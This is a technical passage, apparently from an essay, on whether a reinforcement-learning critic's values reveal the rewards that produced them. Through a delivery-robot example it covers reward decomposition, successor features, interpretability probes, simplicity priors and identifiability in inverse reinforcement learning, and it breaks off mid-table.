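Suppose again that the dock's reward of 10 consists of 7 for recharging and 3 for delivering a parcel. The engineers give the critic two outputs and train one on the recharging reward and the other on the delivery reward. In the storeroom the outputs settle at 6.3 and 2.7, which add up to the usual 9.

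The split is exact because a value is an expected sum of rewards. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) writes it as

R(s,a) = Σ w_i R_i(s,a) and Q(s,a) = Σ w_i Q_i(s,a),

where i runs over the channels, w_i is a channel's weight, and every Q_i evaluates the same policy. The weights stay outside the learned values. If the engineers double the delivery reward and the robot keeps its policy, the storeroom's value becomes 6.3 + 2 × 2.7 = 11.7, and nobody has to retrain the critic.

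The original reason for giving each reward channel its own value function was to speed up learning. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) does this because a single channel usually depends on only a few features of the state. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) uses the same design to teach robots skills.

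Juozapaitis and colleagues used the split in 2019 to explain an agent's choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their method as comparing two actions channel by channel. Suppose the robot stands at a junction, one step from a charger worth 7 and one step from a parcel desk worth 3, and the run ends at either. The explanation for choosing the charger is a gain of 6.3 in recharging and a loss of 2.7 in delivery. Septon, Huber and colleagues tested such breakdowns on users in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). The breakdowns were generally more useful for identifying an agent's priorities than summaries of its behaviour in decisive situations.

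The outputs add up correctly only if they all evaluate the same policy. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes a version of the hybrid architecture that trains each output on the next action that is best for its own channel. At the junction, the recharging output would be 6.3 and the delivery output 2.7. Their sum is 9, but the robot can visit only one of the two places, so the most it can get is 6.3. If it had to choose between the junction and a side room worth 8, it would wrongly pick the junction. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports a counterexample in which separate Q-learning for each channel leads to a suboptimal policy. Training every output on the action that is best for the total fixes the problem, and the junction's outputs become 6.3 for recharging and 0 for delivery.

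### Why the total cannot supply the split

For any function f of states, two outputs equal to f and V − f add up to V, and the recipe from the second section turns each output into a reward channel. The storeroom's value of 9 could be the sum of 6.3 and 2.7, or of 1,009 and −1,000.

Adding a second output does not help if training uses only the sum. In a table, each update then moves both outputs by the same amount. If both start at 0, they end at 4.5 each in the storeroom. If they start at 4 and 0, they end at 6.5 and 2.5, because the difference of 4 never changes. Neither split depends on how much of the value comes from recharging or from parcels. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the agent therefore observes each type of reward separately at every step.

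Some researchers have tried to learn how to split the reward from its total. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method by Grimm and Singh that adds two requirements: an agent must be able to obtain each channel's reward, and a policy that pursues one channel should earn little from the others. At the dock, these requirements would steer the method away from the true split, because any robot that collects the 7 also collects the 3.

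Separate outputs settle which channel a value belongs to, but not which state the reward comes from.

### Successor features

Engineers can also separate the prediction of where the robot will go from the worth of what it finds there. They choose a list of features φ(s) that describe each state, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)·w. The successor features ψ(s) are the expected discounted totals of those features from s onward, so

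ψ(s) = φ(s) + γE[ψ(s')] and V(s) = ψ(s)·w.

The equation for ψ is the Bellman equation with features in place of rewards. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) gives the equation for any set of signals that a critic might predict. With one feature for each state, ψ(s) is a row of M, the matrix of discounted visits from an earlier section.

Suppose one feature marks the storeroom and has a true weight of 0, and another marks the dock and has a true weight of 10. The second half of the table uses different successor features and different weights.

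| State | Original ψ | Value with weights 0 and 10 | Re-mixed ψ | Value with weights 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.9, 0.81 | 8.1 | 0.9, 0.36 | 8.1 |
| Storeroom | 1, 0.9 | 9 | 1, 0.4 | 9 |
| Dock | 0, 1 | 10 | 0, 1 | 10 |

To get the re-mixed version, we subtract half of the first number from the second and raise the first weight by 5 to compensate. In general, if Ψ is the matrix with a row ψ(s) for each state, then for any invertible matrix A

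Ψw = (ΨA)(A⁻¹w).

A network that learned ψ and w together from the total reward could end up with any of these versions. Someone who read the weights 5 and 10 as the rewards in the storeroom and at the dock would wrongly conclude that the storeroom is an end in itself.

The problem disappears if the engineers fix φ in advance and train ψ to predict it. In the storeroom, the second number must then be 0.9, the discounted number of visits to the dock, and a network that gives 0.4 is wrong. The values 8.1, 9 and 10 now determine the weights 0 and 10, and φ(s)·w gives the reward in every room. This calculation needs no map of the building or discount rate, because training ψ already used both.

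The features have to be independent and complete. If a third feature marks a charging light that is on only at the dock, weights of 10 for the dock and 0 for the light give the same values as weights of 7 and 3. If the hallway gives a reward but no feature marks the hallway, no weights will fit the values exactly, which would at least show that something is missing.

### What training leaves in an ordinary critic

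Most critics have neither separate channels nor fixed features. Their hidden layers may still contain information that their output doesn't, because networks can compute the same function in different ways. One network might compute the number of steps d from each room to the dock and output 10 × 0.9^d, while another might store the values 8.1, 9 and 10 without representing distance to the dock.

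Even that distance would be weak evidence about the rewards. A network could use the same formula whether the rewards were 0, 0 and 10 at γ = 0.9 or 3.6, 4 and 10 at γ = 0.5, since both give the same values.

In some cases, inspecting the critic cannot reveal which rewards produced it. Suppose two robots follow the same route through the building, one with each of these sets of rewards. Monte Carlo training uses only the discounted totals, which are 8.1, 9 and 10 for both robots on every run. If the two critics start with the same weights and see the same inputs in the same order, every update is identical, so they end up with the same weights even though they were trained on different rewards.

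TD learning can leave a trace of the rewards in the critic's internal structure because its targets combine rewards with current estimates. While the dock's estimate is 5, the storeroom's target is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the first robot and 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 for the second. The two critics therefore reach the same values through different intermediate estimates.

Lyle et al. (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, derive the path that a table of values follows when it learns by TD in very small steps. The errors shrink at rates that depend on the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose a robot has a 10 per cent chance of switching between two rooms at each step, with γ = 0.9. By the time the average error has fallen to 37 per cent of its starting size, the difference between the two rooms' errors has fallen to 6 per cent of its own starting size. If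 the robot had a 50 per cent chance of switching, that difference would have fallen to 0.005 per cent.

An observer who knew the starting errors could use this to work out how often the robot switches, even if neither room gave any reward. Under Monte Carlo training, both quantities shrink at the same rate, so the observer could learn nothing about the dynamics from them. But when the values are stored in a table, the trace left by TD is temporary, because training eventually removes the errors that contain it.

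### Features learned by TD

A neural network might keep more of this information. Its last hidden layer computes a set of features for each state, and the output is a weighted sum of these features. TD adjusts both the features and the weights.

Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, give the example of a single feature equal to V. With a weight of 1, it predicts the values perfectly but holds no general information about the dynamics. Le Lan and colleagues derive a condition that the features must meet once TD stops changing them. For a critic with one reward, it requires only that some weighted sum of the features equals V, unless the output weights are all zero. The condition doesn't restrict what any other features in the layer represent.

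The critic's features may also stop changing early. Lyle and Rowland point out that when rewards are rare, a critic can predict values close to zero by shrinking its output weights. The updates to the features are proportional to those weights, so the updates shrink too.

Features reflect the dynamics more reliably when the network predicts many rewards at once. Le Lan and colleagues study a network that predicts a separate signal for every state. Under certain conditions, its features tend toward a set that the dynamics preserve, meaning that the average value of any feature at the next state is a weighted sum of the features at the current state. Tang and Munos used random rewards instead. In simulations with 30 states and two features, eight random rewards were enough to capture most of the structure that two features can hold.

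The proofs rely on strong assumptions. Tang and Munos's theorem requires the robot to be as likely to move from one room to another as to move back. Both analyses also assume that training adjusts each state's features independently, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all states. In Le Lan and colleagues' example of three states in a loop, the features never settle.

An ordinary critic predicts a single reward, so these results give no reason to expect it to contain a map of the building. Engineers have to add the extra predictions, such as outputs at several discount rates.

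### Decoding a reward event

Researchers often study a network with a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from the network's hidden activity. Suppose that while the robot is in the storeroom, a probe can predict from the critic's activity that the dock ahead has a charger. The activity carries this information, but the value may not depend on it. If the robot's camera shows the charger, the network's activity will carry traces of the image whether or not training rewarded recharging.

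*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, after randomising all its weights. A probe on the model's activity could still predict, to some extent, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. So anyone who decodes a reward event from a critic should try the same probe on an untrained critic.

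### Showing that the value depends on it

To test for dependence, we have to change the activity and see whether the value changes. Suppose a critic has trained in many buildings, some with a dock that is visibly out of service. We record the activity that signals a broken dock and insert it while the critic evaluates a storeroom next to a working dock.

The size of the change can help show which rewards the critic has learned. If it has learned that only the dock gives a reward, at γ = 0.9, the storeroom's value should fall from 9 to 0 and the hallway's from 8.1 to 0. If it has learned rewards of 3.6 for the hallway, 4 for the storeroom and 10 for the dock, at γ = 0.5, the storeroom's value should fall to 4 and the hallway's to 5.6. As a control, we can insert activity from another building with a working dock, which should leave the values unchanged.

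This test needs a critic that has learned about broken docks. If the dock gave 10 throughout training, the result would show only how the network happens to respond to unfamiliar activity. The two identical critics above would give identical results on every such test.

Different interventions on the same neurons can lead to different conclusions about what information they hold. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a small language model on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activity with their activity on other questions, the preference barely changed. The neurons were almost equally active on every question, so zeroing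 them had removed a nearly constant signal that the preference depended on, rather than information about particular cities.

The same mistake is possible with a critic. Suppose a group of neurons adds 5 to the value of every room. Zeroing them would lower the storeroom's value from 9 to 4, which might look like the loss of a reward. Swapping in their activity from another room would leave the storeroom's value at 9.

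*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims about neural networks, lists assumptions that researchers often leave unstated when they swap activity. One is that they have found every pathway that affects the output. If a second group of neurons also signals the dock, changing the first group might leave the value at 9 even though the value depends on the dock. Another assumption is that the swap does not activate a normally dormant pathway. If it does, the value could fall for a reason unrelated to how the critic usually works.

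Even a well-controlled test shows only what the critic uses to compute the value. If green walls always lead to a working dock, the critic may rely on the wall color. Changing the activity that represents green would then lower the value, even though the color gives no reward.

### Many explanations of one network

A network may also have several explanations that pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every candidate circuit. A circuit is a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed.

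Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits. On average, each had about 536 interpretations, or ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps when the researchers swapped activity. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of interpretations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

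*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method of translating between a network and an algorithm matters too. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. In one experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a grammatical task that they could not do. Limiting the translation to linear functions avoids this result, but the analyst must then assume that the network stores information linearly. If the proof carries over to critics, an analyst with a flexible enough translation could find either set of rewards (0, 0 and 10, or 3.6, 4 and 10) in the same critic.

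### Do the explanations really disagree?

Different circuits can perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance. The researchers also trained small models to follow two different rules, and their method correctly detected the difference.

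This weakens the worry that every additional circuit is a rival explanation, but does not remove it, because Méloux and colleagues found different algorithms as well as different locations for the same one. They caution that their toy networks may not be representative. However, Yavuz found a related kind of redundancy in pretrained language models. Replacing the activity of 12 neurons changed the answer to 28 two-step questions, and in 17 of those cases two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

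We can trace a value without a unique explanation if all the explanations that fit give the same source state. Suppose 85 circuits fit a critic, and in all of them the storeroom's value falls to 0 when we insert the signal for a broken dock. Then we do not have to choose among the circuits to conclude that the value depends on that signal, but we would if the value stayed at 9 in some of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence and using more varied interventions to narrow them down. Interventions can only separate explanations that predict different results, so they cannot recover a reward difference that training never recorded in the network.

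### Values in how an agent divides the world

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that a search for an agent's values should look beyond its rewards and the values it has learned from them. An agent also has to divide the world into the states and options it plans with. Aronowitz claims that in people, and in other agents with limited computing power and changing values, this division is part of what the agent values.

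Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. She no longer believes that she must keep meat and dairy separate, but when she plans lunch she still asks, "Should I have meat or dairy?" She could have asked whether to eat something spicy, and might then have chosen a different meal. Her past values, rather than her present beliefs and feelings, explain why she divides her options this way.

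One reply is that such divisions merely reflect values found elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. A designer who wants a program to escape from hedge mazes can fix the reward first and then choose the description of the maze that allows the best plans for the least computation. A floor plan might be enough for escaping, but a program that trims hedges would need to know their height. In both cases the reward and the task explain the description.

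Aronowitz argues that in people the divisions also have other causes. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Divisions stored in memory can also outlast the values that led to them, since revising them after every change of mind would take a lot of computation. Aronowitz concludes that the divisions carry information about values that current rewards do not, and that they are part of valuing.

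The evidence supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. A habit of marking changes of direction may come from grammar, so it doesn't show that anyone cares about direction. Aronowitz also argues that the theory makes better sense of inner conflict. Hamza, for example, wants to protect birds but chooses windows by the number of panes, although he knows that the coating matters more to birds. On the usual view, he has the right values but divides his options poorly. On Aronowitz's view, he is ambivalent and could resolve the conflict by changing either his values or how he divides his options. Whether this describes Hamza better is open to dispute.

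To trace a critic's values, we only need the divisions to be evidence of past rewards. Suppose engineers train a critic on parcel deliveries, then reward only recharging and retrain it until its values are correct for the new reward. Its hidden layer might still separate rooms with parcels from rooms without them, just as Masha still separates meat from dairy. That separation would be evidence of a reward that no longer affects the critic's values.

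The trace would not show how large the old reward was, or even whether parcels had earned a reward or a penalty. The layer might also separate those rooms only because parcels are easy to see. Aronowitz notes that even for the maze program, where the reward fully explains the description, the same description could be best for many different rewards.

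## Can a preference for simple explanations choose among the candidates?

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, and this preference seems to work for the delivery robot. If the robot always goes from the hallway to the storeroom to the dock, the values 8.1, 9 and 10 imply rewards of 8.1 − 9γ, 9 − 10γ and 10. The hallway and storeroom rewards are both zero only at γ = 0.9, and both are nonzero at any other discount rate. Someone who wants as few rewarded states as possible will therefore choose γ = 0.9 and conclude that only the dock gives a reward.

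Preferring the simpler explanation is better than guessing, because adjusting the discount rate alone eliminated two rewards. If a single discount rate eliminated all but one of the rewards in a building with 1,000 rooms, chance would be a poor explanation.

### When the fewest rewards are the wrong ones

But suppose the true discount rate is 0.99 and the robot pays for electricity, at 0.81 in the hallway and 0.9 in the storeroom. The values are again 8.1, 9 and 10, so choosing the explanation with the fewest rewards gives the wrong discount rate and misses both costs. If electricity became free, that explanation would lead us to expect the hallway's value to stay at 8.1, but a retrained critic would give it 0.99² × 10 ≈ 9.8.

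Those penalties are contrived, since each is exactly 9 per cent of the next room's value. But a risk of breakdown, which cannot be distinguished from discounting using the values alone, produces the same pattern naturally. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 in 11 chance of a breakdown after each step, the values are again 8.1, 9 and 10. The dock is then the only source of reward at either discount rate, so we cannot choose between the rates by counting rewards.

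Choosing the explanation with the fewest nonzero rewards gives a wrong answer when the hallway and the storeroom each have a penalty of 1. With γ = 0.99, the values are 7.81, 8.9 and 10, and no discount rate makes both penalties zero. At γ = 0.89, the storeroom's reward is zero and the hallway has a penalty of 0.11. At γ = 0.878, the hallway's reward is zero and the storeroom has a reward of 0.12. Each of these explanations has two nonzero rewards, while the true one has three.

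### Short descriptions

Preferring the shortest description instead of the fewest rewards would not select the true explanation. In that last example, the truth is easy to state, since every room gives −1 except the dock, which gives 10. But "the reward is the value, and γ is 0" is shorter. It fits any critic and needs no map or policy, yet it implies that each state is valued only for itself and not for what it leads to.

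Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning treats the agent as short-sighted and tends to make a similar choice. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) points out that the rewards this method infers therefore include information about the environment, such as which rooms lead to the dock.

Which description is shortest also depends on what we already have. If we have the critic, we can describe the rewards for γ = 0 by adding only "the reward is the value", which takes almost no extra length. If we have only a map of a 1,000-room building and the robot's route, we can calculate all 1,000 values from "10 at the dock, γ = 0.9", but we have to list them for the explanation with γ = 0.

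### Can simplicity separate a planner from its reward?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes a more general argument against relying on simplicity. It considers an observer who knows everything a person would do in every situation and wants to infer what the person values. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. A pair fits if p(R) equals the person's policy π.

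Without further assumptions, any reward fits, because the planner might ignore it and always produce π. To see whether simplicity helps, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They describe three pairs that always fit but tell us nothing useful about the person:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere;
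- a planner that maximises only the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises only the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Each of the three pairs above is almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward produces π, so a program for π needs to be only slightly longer than a program for that pair. Given π, a few more lines of code build any of the three pairs.

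Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing both parts of a pair barely changes its length. If a planner and a reward R fit the person's behavior, so do −R and a version of the planner that first reverses the sign of its reward. A helper who chose the reversed pair would work toward the opposite of what the person wants.

This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair the shortest. Penalising slow programs does not solve the problem either, because the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this result to the other two pairs if planners can read the reward's source code.

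Their conclusion that simplicity leads to the wrong answer also requires the true pair to be clearly more complex than these. They argue for this but label it a conjecture. A realistic planner would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from mistakes.

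This is the weakest part of the argument. Human biases are complicated, but so is the behaviour they produce. If that behaviour comes from a planner and a reward, the true pair might be the shortest program that generates it, and the three pairs built from the behaviour would then be slightly longer.

Critics also object that the same reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics. A "law" that lists everything that happens is almost as short as the simplest combination of laws and starting conditions, yet physicists find simplicity useful. One answer is that such a list is good enough for predicting what will happen, but not for working out what would happen if something changed, which is what a helper needs the reward for.

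The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. A strict preference for the shorter program would probably rule it out because of its two extra minus signs, but the difference in length is so small that it could depend on the programming language.

### What changes when we know the learning algorithm?

For a critic, the procedure that turns rewards into values plays the role of the planner. Each of Armstrong and Mindermann's alternatives has an equivalent for a critic, but we can rule out these equivalents by checking the training code.

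| Alternative explanation of a person | Equivalent for the critic's 8.1, 9 and 10 | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards | Outputs these numbers whatever the rewards are | An update rule that uses rewards |
| Maximises the immediate reward | γ = 0, with rewards of 8.1, 9 and 10 | The discount setting |
| Minimises the immediate reward | γ = 0, with rewards of −8.1, −9 and −10 and the output's sign reversed | The discount setting or the sign in the code |
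| True planner and reward, both reversed | γ = 0.9, with a reward of −10 at the dock and the output's sign reversed | The sign in the code |

In a training program, engineers write the reward and the update rule as separate code, so the division between them is real. A human brain has no such code, and the simplest account of someone's behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward at all.

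Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give an example in which looking inside an agent helps show what it wants. Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. If her algorithm calculates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good, she wants the money. If it estimates her chances from Bob's confidence and calls when her chances are poor, she wants him to win. This inference works only if the names in her algorithm mean what they appear to mean. That is easy to check for names like "reward" and "discount" in a program, but a critic's learned weights have no names to check.

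Knowing that the engineers used TD learning is not enough, because every discount rate below 1 is compatible with it. Even if we also know the discount rate, the environment and the policy, the simplest rewards that fit the value function may not be the ones that produced it. For example, if the robot uses the storeroom's two doors equally, rewards of 0 and 0 are simpler than 5 and −5, but the real rewards could be 5 and −5. Similarly, a single reward of 10 for recharging is simpler than 7 for recharging and 3 for delivering a parcel, but the robot could have received the 7 and the 3.

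### Rewards that depend only on the state

Instead of a general preference for simplicity, we can make a specific assumption about the rewards and check whether it is plausible. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that rewards depend only on the state. Their method trains one program to distinguish an expert's moves from a learner's, while the learner tries to make its moves indistinguishable from the expert's. The first program scores each move from s to s' as

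g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Once the learner matches the expert, this score equals the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). If the environment is deterministic and meets one more condition, g is the true reward and h is the true value function, each up to a constant.

That condition requires every state to be linked to every other. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

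Suppose two state-only rewards produce the same behaviour. They can differ only by γf(s') − f(s) for some function f. Since both rewards depend only on the state, this difference cannot depend on the action, so f must have the same value at every state the agent can reach from s. If all states are linked, f is the same everywhere, and the rewards differ only by a constant.

The delivery robot's building fails this condition because nothing links the hallway to the other rooms, so we cannot tell whether the dock gives a reward of 10 or the storeroom has a penalty of 1 and the dock gives nothing. In the first case, going straight to the dock is worth 9 and going through the storeroom is worth 8.1. In the second, the routes are worth 0 and −0.9. The direct route is better by 0.9 in both cases, so the robot behaves the same way.

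If the robot could wait in any room and collect that room's reward again, all the states would be linked. A robot that earned 10 per step at the dock would benefit from staying there, while one that earned nothing would not. A critic can be used to distinguish the two cases without this change, because the dock's learned value is 10 in one and 0 in the other.

The result can fail in random environments. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment where every action leads to a completely random state. All the states are linked, but the agent can't influence where it goes, so it acts randomly no matter which state gives the most reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore states the theorem only for deterministic environments, and also requires γ to be above 0. *Rethinking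 Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports other cases that meet the linking condition but still fail, and replaces that condition with one on the rank of a matrix of transition probabilities.

When its assumptions hold, the method can find rewards that remain useful after the environment changes. Fu and colleagues inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged robot that ran forwards, then disabled two of its legs and trained it again. The retrained robot scored 130 with the inferred reward and 316 with the true reward, while a policy copied from the original robot scored −59.

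For a critic, if we assume that rewards depend only on the state, we can no longer move reward between actions. But this assumption does not help us find the discount rate, because every explanation of the three-room chain can use such rewards.

### What a deadline reveals

Kim and colleagues allow rewards that depend on actions but assume that every run has the same known length. They study deterministic environments and agents that earn a bonus for unpredictability. Such an agent takes each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of the route's total reward, so the relative frequency of two routes from the same start determines the difference between their total rewards.

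We need enough different routes to solve for the reward of each move. Kim and colleagues prove that when the agent can get from any move to any other, long enough runs determine every reward, up to a constant, if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop.

For example, suppose a robot has to change floors at every step, so every loop has an even number of steps. Adding 1 to every upstairs reward changes the total reward of all routes from the same starting point by the same amount, so it does not affect the robot's behaviour. If the robot can stay on one floor for a step, routes can differ in how much time they spend upstairs, and the extra reward affects its choices. Kim and colleagues therefore advise that a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences from its path through a maze should let the mouse stand still.

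The deadline helps because only the immediate reward matters when an agent has one step left. A critic that takes the number of remaining steps as an input reveals this reward directly, much as an output with γ = 0 does. Cao and colleagues extend Kim and colleagues' result to random environments, but both results require rewards that don't change as the deadline approaches.

### Known zeros and anchor actions

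Knowing one reward can be enough to find the discount rate. If we know the robot's route and that the hallway gives no reward, then 8.1 = γ × 9, so γ is 0.9. If we know that the storeroom also gives no reward, we can check this result, because 9 = γ × 10 gives the same rate.

This check can miss a mistake. In the electricity example, both rooms have costs and the true rate is 0.99, but assuming both costs are zero gives 0.9 both times. Still, the claim that a particular room gives no reward is easier to test than a general preference for few rewards, because a record of the rewards in that room would settle it.

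Economists often assume instead that they know the reward for one action in every state, which they call an anchor action. Geng and colleagues give the example of a firm that stays out of a market and earns nothing from it. econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, documentation for tools that infer rewards, shows why this is enough for an agent that earns a bonus for unpredictability. If the anchor action a₀ has a known reward r₀(s), then

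V(s) = r₀(s) + γE[V(s')] − λ log π(a₀|s),

where the average is over the states that a₀ leads to. If we know the dynamics, γ, λ and the policy, only V is unknown, and discounting guarantees a single solution. The values and the policy together then determine every other reward.

Suppose the anchor is waiting, which leaves the robot in the same room. The equation becomes

V(s) = (r₀(s) − λ log π(a₀|s))/(1 − γ).

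Suppose γ is 0.9, λ is 1 and the robot waits on 41 per cent of its steps in the storeroom. If we assume the reward for waiting is 0, the storeroom has a value of about 9. But if the true reward is −0.5, the correct value is about 4. An error of 0.5 in the anchor therefore produces an error of 5 in the value, and both versions fit the robot's behaviour equally well. We could use a critic to detect the error, once we add the bonuses for unpredictability that an ordinary critic leaves out.

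Economists accept such assumptions partly because they need to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had varied too little for past data to show the effects of a cut, so researchers inferred car owners' preferences and simulated lower taxes.

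### Reporting every candidate

We don't always have to choose one explanation. Suppose engineers know the robot's route and know that γ is between 0.9 and 0.99. Then the dock's reward is 10, the storeroom's is between −0.9 and 0, and the hallway's is between −0.81 and 0. Without the dock's reward, the hallway's value would be 8.1 − 10γ², which is between −1.70 and 0. So under every candidate, the hallway isn't worth visiting for its own sake.

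A Bayesian method gives each candidate a probability. It starts with a prior, which is how likely each candidate seemed before the observer saw the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a posterior over rewards can help engineers train policies that work well for many plausible rewards, or decide what data to collect next.

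When several candidates fit perfectly, their probabilities depend on the prior. Suppose we think γ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.99, and that each room's reward comes from a bell curve centred on 0. If the curve's standard deviation is 10, then given the values 8.1, 9 and 10, the probability that γ = 0.9 is 50.2 per cent. If the standard deviation is 1, the probability is 68 per cent. More training data cannot change either figure, because the values are already exact.

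A prior that favours few rewards can make us certain of one candidate. If we allow even a small chance that a room's reward is exactly zero, the probability that γ is 0.9 becomes 100 per cent, because γ = 0.99 would require rewards of exactly −0.81 and −0.9, which have zero probability under such a prior. In the electricity example, the same reasoning would make us certain of the wrong answer.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training on people's preferences determines only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of responses that people compared. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore infer a posterior distribution over a language model's possible rewards instead of a single reward.

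They first trained language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then compared each trained model's responses with the original model's and tried to infer the reward, which they assumed was a weighted sum of fixed text features. They split the data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the average reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself or breaking off abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. The posterior was also wider for text unlike the training data, and an auditor could take that as a sign not to trust the inferred reward there.

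These results are good evidence that the method can find a useful reward, but weaker evidence that it removes ambiguity. Bou and colleagues treat each response as a single action with nothing after it, so they don't have to separate immediate reward from future reward. Their approximation also treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. If two features always rise and fall together, the data determine only the sum of their weights, but the approximation can become almost certain about each weight. A narrower posterior therefore does not prove that fewer rewards fit the data.

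## What goes wrong when a stored value is mistaken for a reward?

Suppose engineers accept the shortest explanation of the delivery robot's critic, in which each state's value is its reward and the discount rate γ is 0. They then train a new robot on rewards of 8.1 in the hallway, 9 in the storeroom and 10 at the dock, with the usual γ of 0.9. Going straight from the hallway to the dock is now worth 8.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 17.1, and going through the storeroom is worth 24.3, so the new robot takes the detour. If it can also wait in a room, it never reaches the dock, because waiting in the storeroom forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, while moving on to the dock, where the run ends, is worth 18.

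The engineers have combined the rewards from one explanation with the discount rate from another. At γ = 0.9, those rewards would produce values of 24.3, 18 and 10 along the old route, not the critic's values.

### A small share of value can be enough

Marklund and colleagues show that an agent can fail completely even when its reward function contains only a little of the value function. In their three-state environment, the common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the terminal goal gives a large reward M.

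The agent can move or stay. If it moves from the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. If it moves from the instrumental goal, it always reaches the terminal goal. The agent can stay in the common state or the instrumental goal indefinitely, but it always returns from the terminal goal to the common state after one step.

Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step, without discounting. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15, the values used for one of their diagrams. An agent that always moves takes 17 steps on average to complete a loop, 15 of them in the common state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per loop, or about 1.12 per step, the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

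We can define values without discounting by subtracting the best average reward from each step's reward and adding up the differences over the future. Reaching the instrumental goal from the common state takes 15 steps on average, and each step's reward is 1.12 below the best average, so the instrumental goal is worth 16.76 more than the common state. The terminal goal is worth 2.12 more than the instrumental goal. Only the differences between values matter here, so we can set the common state's value to 0.

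A learned reward r̂ "conflates" reward and value to degree β if

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

apart from a constant and a positive scale factor. Here β is above 0 and at most 1. The table shows the true reward and three mixtures.

| | True reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.15 | β = 1, the value itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 0.78 | 1.66 | 16.76 |
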